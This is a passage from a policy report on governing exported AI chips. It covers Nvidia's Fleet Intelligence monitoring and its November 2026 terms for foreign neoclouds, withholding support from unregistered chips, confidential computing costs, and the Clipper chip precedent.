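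Companies also complain about how Washington makes these rules. The chip industry's trade group, SIA (2025), said the Biden administration had written the AI Diffusion Rule without formally consulting industry. The same complaint applies to the November rule, which took effect on the day it was published, before the comment period. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of rentals that predate the rule "contestable", which leaves operators unsure whether they face penalties for old contracts. BIS can still amend the rule after reading the comments, but operators with Chinese customers have to act by February regardless.

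The critics have a better case on enforcement. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) asks how the government will measure whether the controls work. A fall in declared Chinese rentals would not be enough to show that they do, since Chinese companies could have either stopped renting or started renting through front companies.

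Lenders may end up doing some of BIS's enforcement. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects with no clear way to comply with US rules could struggle to get funding. A bank cannot easily audit a data center's tenants, but it could ask for signed records of where the chips are and how much computing each account uses. If BIS said it would accept such records as evidence of compliance, governed chips would make a project easier to finance. In the earlier loan example, lowering the interest rate by two percentage points is worth nearly $1,300 per chip, and the government would not have to pay for it.

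## Drivers, firmware and support reserved for registered chips

Licenses and subsidies mostly reward a buyer around the time of purchase. A chip's maker can influence the owner for much longer, because the owner keeps needing software, repairs and spare parts. If Nvidia served only owners who had registered their chips and kept them visible to its monitoring software, an ungoverned chip would fall further behind a governed one every year. In the buyer's comparison, this raises *r*, the expected cost of the ungoverned chip beyond its price.

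Nvidia has not reserved drivers, firmware and support for registered chips. In November 2026 it announced that a large group of foreign customers would have to use its monitoring software, but its main leverage over them is the supply of new chips.

### What a chip needs from its maker

A GPU needs a lot of software to be useful. The *driver* lets a server's operating system send work to the chip. *Firmware* runs on the chip and manages its startup, memory and power. *Libraries* provide ready-made routines, such as matrix multiplication, which Nvidia tunes for each generation of chips and for new kinds of AI model. Owners also need security fixes, spare parts and sometimes an engineer's help.

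| What the maker supplies | How registration could control it | What an unregistered owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers and libraries | Downloads only for registered accounts | Keep an old version or get a copy from someone else |
| Firmware updates | The chip accepts an update only with a permit made for that chip | Keep the old version |
| Security fixes | As for drivers and firmware | Keep the chip off outside networks |
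| Spare parts and warranty | The maker checks the serial number first | Pay an independent repair shop |
| Engineering help | The maker checks the serial number first | Hire experienced staff |

Companies already tie some of these services to serial numbers. Nvidia sold one version of the H100 with a five-year subscription to its business software, which the owner activates with the card's serial number. Since 2014, Hewlett-Packard's server business has given some firmware updates only to owners with a warranty or support contract.

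Drivers are harder to restrict. Nvidia lets people download them without proving that they bought a chip, and in 2022 it published the source code for part of its Linux driver. If it put the files behind a registration page, one registered customer could still share them with many unregistered ones. The restriction would work only if the chip itself could not run without a permit.

Nvidia's chips can already enforce part of this. Since 2014 they have accepted certain firmware only if Nvidia has signed it. As a result, Nouveau, a volunteer-written alternative to Nvidia's own driver, could not run several generations of graphics cards above the low speed at which they start. But the signature only proves that the firmware came from Nvidia, and the same signed file works on every chip of that model. A permit for each registered chip would be much closer to the offline licensing described in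 the first section, and would raise the same fears of remote shutdown.

A single mistake can also undo a software restriction. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit.

### How fast an unsupported chip loses value

Some of the loss comes from breakdowns. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the annual failure rate would have been about 9 percent. The true rate is lower because a restart clears many faults.

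Chip owners lose less from running old software than one might expect. Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017 and dropped it from new versions of its CUDA programming tools in 2025, but owners can still use the older versions. A company that runs the same model every day loses almost nothing by doing so.

A company that wants the newest models loses more without updates. In July 2024, a team that included Nvidia engineers released FlashAttention-3, which made one of the main steps in a language model 1.5 to 2 times faster on the H100. FlashAttention-3 needs a version of CUDA released after the chip went on sale, so an owner with only the original software could not have used it.

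To see how much this could matter, suppose that an ungoverned chip does $32,000 of work over four years, as in the first section. Each year's work is worth 25 percent less than the previous year's because newer chips push prices down. Without support, the value falls faster still, starting in the second year:

| Extra loss per year without support | Value over four years | Cost of losing support |
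|---|---|---|
| 10% | $28,500 | $3,500 |
| 20% | $25,500 | $6,500 |
| 40% | $20,400 | $11,600 |

The buyer in the first section who put the cost of monitoring at $15,000 needed a $7,000 incentive to choose the governed chip. An extra loss of 20 percent a year falls just short of that, and 40 percent is more than enough. For most owners, though, the extra loss is probably closer to 10 percent, since few chips break beyond repair and most useful software is easy to copy.

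### Repair shops for banned chips

Chinese owners of banned Nvidia chips have gone without official support for years. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies, mostly in Shenzhen, specialized in repairing these chips, mainly H100s and A100s. One had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before moving into AI chips in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers, where it could simulate a customer's data center. Another could repair up to 200 a month.

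Together, those two companies could handle 8,400 chips a year. At a failure rate of 9 percent, that would be enough for a fleet of about 93,000 chips, or a fifth of the estimated 450,000 that smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025.

Repairs are also cheap relative to the chips. The larger company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per chip, or about $1,400 to $2,800. Even at the higher price, with 9 percent of chips breaking each year, owners would pay an average of about $250 per chip a year, or $1,000 over four years. Refusing to supply spare parts therefore adds little to *r* where a repair trade exists. It would add more in countries without one, or for newer machines such as Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which have liquid cooling and thousands of internal cables.

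Nvidia told the Financial Times in July 2025 that building data centers from smuggled chips was "a losing proposition", because it provides service and support only for authorized products. The repair trade and the prices that Chinese buyers pay for the chips suggest otherwise.

### Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool

Nvidia's monitoring software began as optional. In December 2025 Reuters revealed that the company had built a way to estimate which country a chip was in. The next day Nvidia published details of an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data centers spot overheating, wasted power and failing parts. The published details did not mention smuggling. In May 2026 Nvidia released the finished product, Fleet Intelligence, for free.

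A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, which displays them on a dashboard and warns the customer about faults. According to Nvidia (2026), the readings cover the GPUs' power, temperature, speed, memory and errors, and the server's disk use, network use and software versions. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period.

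The agent can only read data, not change the server's settings. Its source code is public, so customers can check what it sends. None of the readings identifies who is renting the chips, but a record of when each chip was busy could be commercially sensitive.

The service also uses attestation to check each chip's integrity daily or whenever the customer asks. Nvidia says the service compares the signed measurements with reference values the company creates with each firmware version, and returns a pass or a fail. Hopper chips such as the H200 do not support attestation and can send only the ordinary readings.

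It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence locates a chip. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Star, describes a ping-based method that uses Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based services.

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a simpler system, in which the customer sorts machines into "compute zones", such as a particular data center or country, and each new machine starts out unassigned. The guide mentions no independent check on these labels. A dishonest owner could label a server in Shenzhen as being in Kuala Lumpur. An inventory report based only on these labels would therefore be little better than the owner's word, and an auditor would also need the timing data.

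### Nvidia's terms for neoclouds in November 2026

Nvidia first put pressure on its foreign cloud customers by limiting who could rent its chips. On November 3, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling data center partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), the limit applied worldwide, and Nvidia's sales departments and regional offices told customers about it orally, without issuing a document. Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) describes the limit as guidance for new contracts and says it was unclear whether the guidance was mandatory.

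This would be expensive for some neoclouds. A company that earns $100 million a year, $70 million of it from Chinese customers, would have to replace $21 million of its Chinese business with other customers to keep its revenue. If it found none, it could keep only $28.8 million of Chinese business alongside its existing $30 million from other customers, and would lose 41 percent of its revenue. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes a complaint that the limit "will definitely hurt business".

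Three days later, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to register with the monitoring service Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

The Commerce Department's rule on data centers with Chinese customers took effect on November 19, and sellers soon went beyond it. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that by November 26 sellers were telling neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any capacity went to Chinese companies. On November 26, *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) relayed the report of halted server shipments.

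The government's rule lets a data center rent about 760 H100s' worth of computing to Chinese companies without a license, and more with one, but the sellers allowed none. They had good reason. A mistake about a neocloud's customers could make them liable, and they lose little by turning away a small neocloud when other customers are waiting. To enforce the ban, a seller has to learn who a neocloud's customers are before delivering the chips, which may bother the neocloud more than a location check would.

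On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence and would keep sending people to customers' sites after delivery. Jensen Huang, whom the board had reinstated as chief executive about a week earlier, made the announcement.

The software covers more than 100,000 chips. If Nvidia makes five million data-center chips a year, that is about 2 percent of one year's output and a smaller share of all the Nvidia chips in use.

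### What Nvidia has not specified

Nvidia gave no date for the requirement to begin, as Voltgrid News noted, and named no penalty for refusing. It also left several practical matters open:

- whether neoclouds must register the chips they already own or only new ones;
- what evidence it will accept for Hopper chips;
- whether BIS will see the data directly or only what the customer hands over;
- how long a chip can stay silent before Nvidia treats it as missing.

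The penalty matters most. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that the agent is read-only, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off chips that turned up in China, though it might be able to trace how they got there. Nvidia can therefore only refuse support or refuse to supply new chips. As with export licenses, the threat to refuse new chips works on a growing neocloud but not on a shell company that needed only one order.

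### Partner status compared with a requirement

The early-November condition was an inducement, because a Malaysian cloud company could refuse to register, give up official partner status and still try to buy Nvidia chips through a reseller. The strength of the inducement depended on the value of partner status, and during a shortage the main benefit of that status may be earlier delivery. By the earlier estimate, a day of delay costs a neocloud about $50 per chip after allowing for idle time and running costs, so getting chips 30 days sooner is worth about $1,500 per chip.

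The November 30 terms are closer to compulsion, because a neocloud that needs new Nvidia chips can hardly refuse them. The reported limits on Chinese customers work the same way, but they control who uses the chips without making the chips governed.

Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence "by all means" if promising to use it helped customers get export licenses. He worries that the new export rules add compliance work for honest Malaysian customers who have already passed background checks. Nvidia can make the software a condition of sale, but only BIS can give its users preference in licensing, and BIS has not promised to do so.

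### Servicing chipmaking machines

Governments have previously tried withholding support for chipmaking machines. ASML's lithography machines need regular adjustment, replacement parts and visits from specialist engineers. In 2024 the company earned €6.5 billion of its €28.3 billion revenue from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold.

In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a license. American equipment makers withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese memory chip maker, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. Yangtze Memory still kept producing chips. The restriction did not cover non-American engineers, which helps explain why Congress has considered tighter limits on servicing in the MATCH Act.

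Withholding service should work much better on lithography machines than on GPUs. A GPU can run for years without servicing, and an owner with 10,000 of them can do without the ones that break. A chip factory may have only a few lithography machines of a given type, so a single breakdown can hold up the whole production line. ASML sells only a few hundred machines a year and installs them itself, so it knows where they are. Nvidia sells millions of chips through server makers and resellers and often doesn't know who ends up with them. If even a chip factory kept working without service, a ban on GPU support is unlikely to shut down many ungoverned data centers.

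### Who suffers when chips go unpatched

Denying security fixes to unregistered chips could hurt people who had no say in whether the chips were registered. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a serious flaw in software that many clouds use to share Nvidia GPUs among customers. An attacker who rented part of a machine could take control of all of it, including other customers' data and models. If Nvidia had given the fix only to clouds with registered chips, customers of other clouds would have stayed exposed, probably without knowing it.

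Cisco, which makes network equipment, offers a reasonable compromise. It gives fixes for serious flaws to owners without a support contract, though they may need to provide the product's serial number. Nvidia could similarly publish security fixes for everyone and reserve faster libraries and engineering help for registered chips. It would have to maintain security fixes separately from performance updates, which software companies often combine in one release. The policy would also weaken the incentive to register, because smugglers would get the fixes too. That seems acceptable, since withholding fixes would do little to deter a smuggler who keeps the chips off the internet anyway.

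### Second-hand buyers

Registration can also hurt honest buyers of used chips. Suppose a university buys 64 used H100s from a neocloud that then goes bankrupt. If the neocloud never released its registration, the university may be unable to prove that it owns the chips lawfully, and would then lose support for them.

In 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which stops anyone from setting up a lost or stolen iPhone without the owner's password. Officials reported that iPhone thefts fell by about 40 percent in San Francisco and 25 percent in New York in the following year. But recyclers have had to scrap working phones that their previous owners forgot to unlock. Withdrawing support from a chip would probably deter theft and smuggling less than a lock that disables the device completely, as Activation Lock does.

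Difficult resale also makes governed chips less attractive to their first owners. If an owner expects to resell a chip for $8,000 and awkward transfer rules cut the price by a quarter, the rules cost the owner $2,000. That loss adds to *c* and could cancel much of what the lever adds to *r*. Nvidia could avoid most of this loss by letting buyers register a used chip with a bill of sale, and by publishing a way for them to check a serial number before paying.

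### Antitrust questions

A company that dominates a market has less legal freedom to set conditions than a small one. In 1992 the US Supreme Court allowed independent repair companies to take Kodak to trial for refusing to sell them parts for its copiers, and they eventually won. A chipmaker that withheld parts or firmware from independent repairers could face a similar claim, though it could argue that it was trying to prevent illegal exports.

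Nvidia's neocloud terms have a more specific weakness, because they apply only to companies outside the United States. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, a large American neocloud that competes with some of those companies. A Malaysian competitor could argue that Nvidia is burdening the rivals of a company it partly owns. Nvidia could reply that the risk of smuggling is higher abroad. That reply is stronger for Malaysia, which is on BIS's list of high-risk countries, than for Norway.

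Press reports in 2024 said the US Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia penalized customers who also bought rivals' chips. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena, and the department had brought no antitrust case by the end of 2025. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law in connection with an earlier acquisition. The scrutiny Nvidia faced in Washington in late November 2026 was about exports, and Martin reports that Huang was due to testify before Congress about Chinese access to the company's chips.

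Nvidia has asked Congress to write the new remote-access rules into law. A law or BIS license condition that also required location checks would greatly reduce the antitrust risk, because Nvidia could say it was following government orders. That defense is harder to make for a limit that its sales staff passed on by word of mouth.

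## Security features as a selling point

A chipmaker could try to make buyers want governance hardware for its security benefits, rather than making ungoverned chips worse by withholding support. The secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity to a regulator can also show the chip's owner that it is genuine and running the right software. Nvidia's location check already builds on security functions the company sells to protect customers' data, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025).

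*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that US export controls and AI companies' demand for security could push chipmakers toward the same design. Owners could then use a chip's signed statements to show that it is still where it should be and doing the work they reported.

Security protection and governance reporting share hardware, but a buyer can usually have the protection and leave the reporting off. In that case, the protection gives the buyer no reason to accept governance.

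### How confidential computing works

The main security feature is *confidential computing*, which protects data while a computer is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects stored files and messages in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to use it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it.

Suppose an AI company wants to run its model on a neocloud's server. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the main steps:

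1. The server's main processor (CPU) sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with keys that the neocloud's own software never receives.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode, which keeps the neocloud's software out of its memory.
3. The CPU and GPU encrypt what they send each other. Blackwell GPUs in the same server also encrypt the traffic between them.
4. The CPU and GPU produce signed reports on their identity and software. A verification service compares the reports with known good values.
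5. If the reports match, the AI company releases the key that decrypts its model, and the model runs inside the protected area.

The check usually happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow down later requests.

Confidential computing protects an AI company's model weights and its users' data from the neocloud that hosts them, the neocloud's staff and other customers on the same machine. IT-Online reports that Google also uses it to offer Gemini models on customers' own premises, where it keeps the customer from copying the model and keeps the customer's prompts private.

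Nvidia acknowledges that confidential computing doesn't fix flaws in the application or stop someone from shutting the server down. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that current versions weren't built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to spy on the traffic between a server's CPU and its memory. They recovered signing keys from an up-to-date Intel server and used them to get around Nvidia's protection as well.

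That attack requires physical access to the server, which a dishonest neocloud has. A regulator checking a chip's location faces the same problem, because whoever holds the chip is also the most likely to cheat. CNAS therefore expects research on protecting models to make governance features more secure too. This is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't show that buyers will turn on the governance features.

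### What the protection costs

Security features barely slow the GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B300 at 99.8 percent of normal speed, but the whole system answered users' requests 13 to 27 percent more slowly. Nearly all the slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU, or between GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid traced part of the slowdown in confidential mode to instructions sent from the CPU to the GPU, which each take about 12 microseconds longer. vLLM, a common program for running language models, sent about 185 instructions for each step of writing an answer. This adds about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5 milliseconds. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of the delay.

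The results therefore depend heavily on the software and the type of work. The table also draws on *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) and *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026).

| Work | Chips | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering users, adapted software | 1 B200 | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
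| The same, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Large model, long answers | 8 B200s | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Large model, short answers | 8 B200s | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Large model, adapted software | B300s | 1–7.5% | Nvidia |
| Answering users | 1 H100 | 15–17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 10–12% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Adjusting a trained model | 8 B300s or H200s | 18–32% | Verma and Drean |

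Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide by the slower speed, while the table uses the normal speed throughout. Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of the 14 settings it tested reached that level. The average loss was about 4 percent.

In the first section's example, a governed chip does $50,000 of work over its life. If it always ran in confidential mode, a 3 percent loss would cost $1,500, a 12 percent loss $6,000 and a 35 percent loss $17,500. An AI company whose model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train may gladly pay $1,500 or $6,000 per chip. A university training models on public data would gain almost nothing from the mode, but it can leave it off.

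### Theft deterrence

Apple's Activation Lock shows that customers can come to like a control feature. It lets a remote server control whether a phone will work, yet owners accept it because it makes the phone less valuable to a thief.

The drops in iPhone theft described earlier are weaker evidence than they seem. The figures came from officials who had campaigned for such locks, and they compare one year with the next, so they include the effects of any other changes in crime or policing. A comparison between brands is more informative. In the first five months of 2014, thefts of Apple devices fell in New York, while thefts of Samsung phones, most of which had no such lock, rose by more than 40 percent. The lock probably protected iPhones, but some thieves seem to have switched to other phones.

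Location checks would deter theft less than Activation Lock does, because a stolen chip would keep working. The Chip Security Act would not change this, because it does not require a "kill switch", according to a clause quoted by CAIS Action Fund. A location check might help police find a stolen chip, but only if the thief connects it to the internet.

AI chips sit in guarded buildings, so the benefit of an anti-theft lock is probably small. If thieves took one chip in every thousand each year, the expected loss on a $30,000 chip would be $30 a year, or $120 over four years. A lock that prevented 40 percent of thefts would save the owner $48 per chip over those four years.

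Chips are easier to steal in transit. In October 2021, thieves took a truckload of graphics cards from the manufacturer EVGA in California. EVGA refused to honor warranties on the stolen cards, which it could identify by serial number alone.

### Counterfeits, faults and audits

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) explains that attestation can show that a chip is a real Nvidia product with the latest security updates. This would be most useful to someone buying used chips from a stranger. Large owners want similar checks on hardware they already have. CNAS notes that Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers.

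Owners also gain from Fleet Intelligence's fault warnings. If these prevented a 1 percent loss of working time, they would be worth about $500 over the life of the example chip.

The last benefit is easier audits. O'Gara and colleagues argue that location checks could give owners a cheap way to prove they have not diverted their chips. Suppose an on-site inspection costs the owner $40,000 in staff time and disruption, and inspectors come twice a year for four years. Replacing all eight visits with location checks would save $320,000, which is $32 per chip for an owner of 10,000 chips and $3,200 per chip for an owner of 100. The saving could matter a lot to a small owner, though inspectors would rarely visit a site that small so often.

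A bank or hospital might also use signed records to show a regulator how it protects personal data. The records would be only part of the evidence, since Nvidia warns that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself".

### Whether buyers can have the protection without the reporting

Let *s* be the value of a security feature to the buyer. If the buyer can have it with or without location reporting, *s* belongs on both sides of the buyer's comparison:

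(*v*<sub>g</sub> + *s*) − *p*<sub>g</sub> − *c* + *b* ≥ (*v*<sub>u</sub> + *s*) − *p*<sub>u</sub> − *r*

A security feature affects the buyer's choice only if the ungoverned chip lacks it. If both chips have it, the two *s* terms cancel, however valuable the feature is. Confidential computing can therefore give a buyer a reason to replace an old chip that doesn't support it, but no reason to turn on location checks on the new one.

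Most of the benefits fail this test:

| Benefit | How to get it without reporting locations to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Verify the chips' signed reports, without timing the replies |
| Theft deterrence | Use a lock that only the owner controls, or give the maker the serial numbers of stolen chips |
| Detecting counterfeits and tampering | Check each chip's key on delivery and its software at startup |
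| Fleet health monitoring | Run monitoring software on the owner's own servers |
| Easier privacy audits | Show the auditor signed records of the software |
| Easier export audits | Not possible, because the auditor needs to know where the chips are |

Nvidia already sells the first benefit separately. On October 21, 2026, it introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run protected models on a whole rented server and manage the software themselves, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Nvidia's product page says these customers also verify the environment themselves. Confidential computing also works on Hopper chips such as the H200, with a different form of attestation from the one Fleet Intelligence uses. An H200 owner can therefore protect a model without disclosing the chip's location.

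For fleet health, Nvidia has long offered Data Center GPU Manager, a free program that owners can run without sending the readings to Nvidia.

Easier export audits are the exception, but they can persuade only buyers whose regulator or supplier demands proof of location.

### Tying the benefits to location checks

A chipmaker could make a security benefit depend on complying with governance, even if the two are technically separable. When customers verify an Nvidia chip, they can check whether Nvidia has revoked the certificate that authenticates the chip's key. Nvidia could revoke the certificates of chips that stop responding to location checks. AI companies would then refuse to send their models to those chips, so a neocloud that hosts other companies' models would lose business. This would also give Nvidia a new power over honest owners, who might reasonably see it as a backdoor.

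AI companies could impose the condition themselves through what Petrie and colleagues call "controlled deployment", in which a model runs only on approved chips. For example, Google could offer Gemini on a bank's premises only if the bank's chips could prove their location. Access to a leading model could be worth far more to the bank than any of the benefits in the table. But a buyer satisfied with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could ignore the offer.

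Neither condition would affect a company that runs its own model on smuggled chips, because it doesn't need to prove anything to anyone.

### The buyers who want it most

AI companies with valuable models are the most obvious customers for confidential computing. Sina reports that Cohere plans to use Confidential Bare Metal, and Nvidia says that Apple uses Nvidia's technology for its private AI service on Google Cloud. Banks and health services also have strong reasons to protect personal data. Most of these companies want new Nvidia chips, work with large cloud providers and have a lot to lose from breaking export rules. They are unlikely to switch to smuggled chips, so a security feature would mostly benefit buyers who would choose lawful chips anyway.

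Neoclouds are more likely to leave, but they care more about getting chips quickly. Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis calls rapid delivery non-negotiable for neoclouds and warns of significant security gaps among providers (theCUBE, *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*). *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds that chip buyers are poorly equipped to judge security, which makes it harder for a chipmaker to charge for a better design.

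Some neoclouds would gain from security features because their customers want protection. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 75 percent of organizations said they were adopting confidential computing. But only 18 percent had it in production, and the industry group that promotes the technology helped run the survey. If a fifth of customers paid 5 percent more for protected servers, the neocloud in the earlier example, with 10,000 chips and $210 million in yearly revenue, would bring in an extra $2.1 million a year, or $840 per chip over four years. Even if Nvidia provided the feature only with location checks, that would be far less than the $7,000 inducement that the more reluctant buyer in the first section needed.

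Governments are the hardest customers to win over with security features. Many would pay for secrecy, and some would seriously consider other suppliers. But a defense ministry may worry more about American intelligence agencies than about a cloud company's staff. Even if it verifies every chip itself, it still has to trust keys and firmware from an American company. A ministry in Beijing could easily see a Huawei chip with weaker security as safer.

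## Guarantees against remote shutdown and data collection

Even if a foreign ministry can test what its American chips do today, it can't know what American law will require of them in three years. Economists call this a *commitment problem*: a promise would benefit both sides, but nobody believes it because the side making it could gain by breaking it later. Before a sale, the US government needs the buyer's consent and has good reason to ask only for location checks. Once the buyer has installed 10,000 chips and written its software for them, replacing them would be very expensive, and Washington could demand more.

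Buyers have some grounds for this fear. Congress has yet to pass the Chip Security Act, but Representative Bill Foster, one of its cosponsors, plans a stricter bill for next year. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip could not connect until the license was verified, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The original Senate version of the Act ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* takes this to mean slowing them down or switching them off. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence went from an opt-in service to a requirement for foreign neoclouds in less than a year.

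In the buyer's comparison, the monitoring cost *c* includes whatever the buyer expects Washington to demand later:

*c* = *c*<sub>location</sub> + *q*<sub>w</sub> × *c*<sub>workload</sub> + *q*<sub>d</sub> × *c*<sub>shutdown</sub>

Here *q*<sub>w</sub> and *q*<sub>d</sub> are the buyer's estimates of the chances of a later demand for workload reports and of a shutdown. Suppose location checks cost the buyer $500 over a chip's life, workload reports would cost $6,000, and a shutdown would cost $25,000, half of the chip's $50,000 of work. If the buyer puts the chances at 20 and 10 percent, *c* is $500 + $1,200 + $2,500 = $4,200. Nearly 90 percent of that comes from the risk of reports and a shutdown, neither of which has happened yet. A guarantee that halved both chances would be worth $1,850 per chip, more than the $1,500 subsidy in the earlier example, and might cost the government very little.

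### Location, workload and shutdown

Buyers often treat any governance feature as a way to spy on them and switch off their chips. These are separate capabilities:

| Capability | What an outsider gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting location | Which chip replied and roughly where it is | Ping-based location verification |
| Reporting workloads | How hard the chip is working, or on what | A signed count of operations |
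| Disabling the chip | The power to slow or stop it | Offline licensing |

Location checks and shutdown controls can be built separately, since a chip can answer pings for its whole life without giving anyone a way to turn it off, and offline licensing can stop a chip without revealing its location.

Firmware makes the separation less secure because a later update from Nvidia could add a capability that the chip lacked when the buyer tested it. The buyer can refuse the update, but would then also miss any security fixes included in it.

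### The H20 summons

Nvidia designed the H20, a slower Hopper-generation chip, to meet US limits on exports to China. The Trump administration restricted it in April 2025 and relented in July. Within weeks, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks". According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users or be shut down remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence, though it could point to American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips.

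Nvidia denied the charge. In a post on August 5, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that chipmakers should never build them because hackers would eventually find any hidden control. He rejected the comparison with software that finds or wipes a lost phone because the phone's owner controls that software. Fleet Intelligence was consistent with this distinction while customers could choose whether to install it, but is less so now that foreign neoclouds must install it.

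Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025. In August, it told investors it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion in the following quarter if political tensions eased, but it sold about $50 million. Press reports described a series of Chinese instructions over those months. In August, officials discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had made for China. By November, Beijing had ordered state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips, and in 2026 it rationed the more powerful H200.

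China probably had stronger reasons than the backdoor allegation for discouraging purchases of US chips. In July 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found the remark insulting and that regulators then moved to discourage purchases. Beijing also wanted customers for its own chipmakers.

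The regulator made its accusation about a chip with no known location feature, so Nvidia can't avoid suspicion in Beijing by leaving such features out. Including one, however, would give the regulator an actual feature to cite.

### The Clipper chip

Reber's post compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it to encrypt telephone calls while leaving the police a way to listen:

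1. Each chip contained its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key.
3. Police with legal authorization could get both halves from the agencies, recover the call's key and listen.

To promote the Clipper chip, the US government tried two of the levers now under discussion for AI chips. It bought thousands of Clipper phones, and in 1994 it promised easier export licenses for products that gave it access to encrypted communications, while strong encryption without such access remained hard to export. Neither lever worked. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, only one commercial phone ever included the chip, and according to CSIS, foreign companies advertised their products as free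 of American access. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its limits on exporting strong encryption.

The design was also flawed because the receiving phone checked the access field with a checksum of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a caller could try random fields until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on his test equipment. The call then stayed encrypted, but the field was useless to the police. The attack didn't let anybody else in, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy mistakenly describes it as unauthorized access through the backdoor.

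Clipper is a good precedent for how buyers might react to workload reports, because it exposed what people were saying. It is a weaker precedent for location checks, which don't reveal what a chip is computing. Clipper's customers could also get strong encryption elsewhere, including from PGP, a free program that anyone could copy, whereas nobody can copy a Blackwell chip.

### What the Chip Security Act promises

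To see how much various guarantees would help, suppose a state-owned bank in Brazil wants 5,000 chips. Its directors expect to follow the export rules, but they worry that Washington might use the chips against them in a trade dispute or diplomatic crisis.

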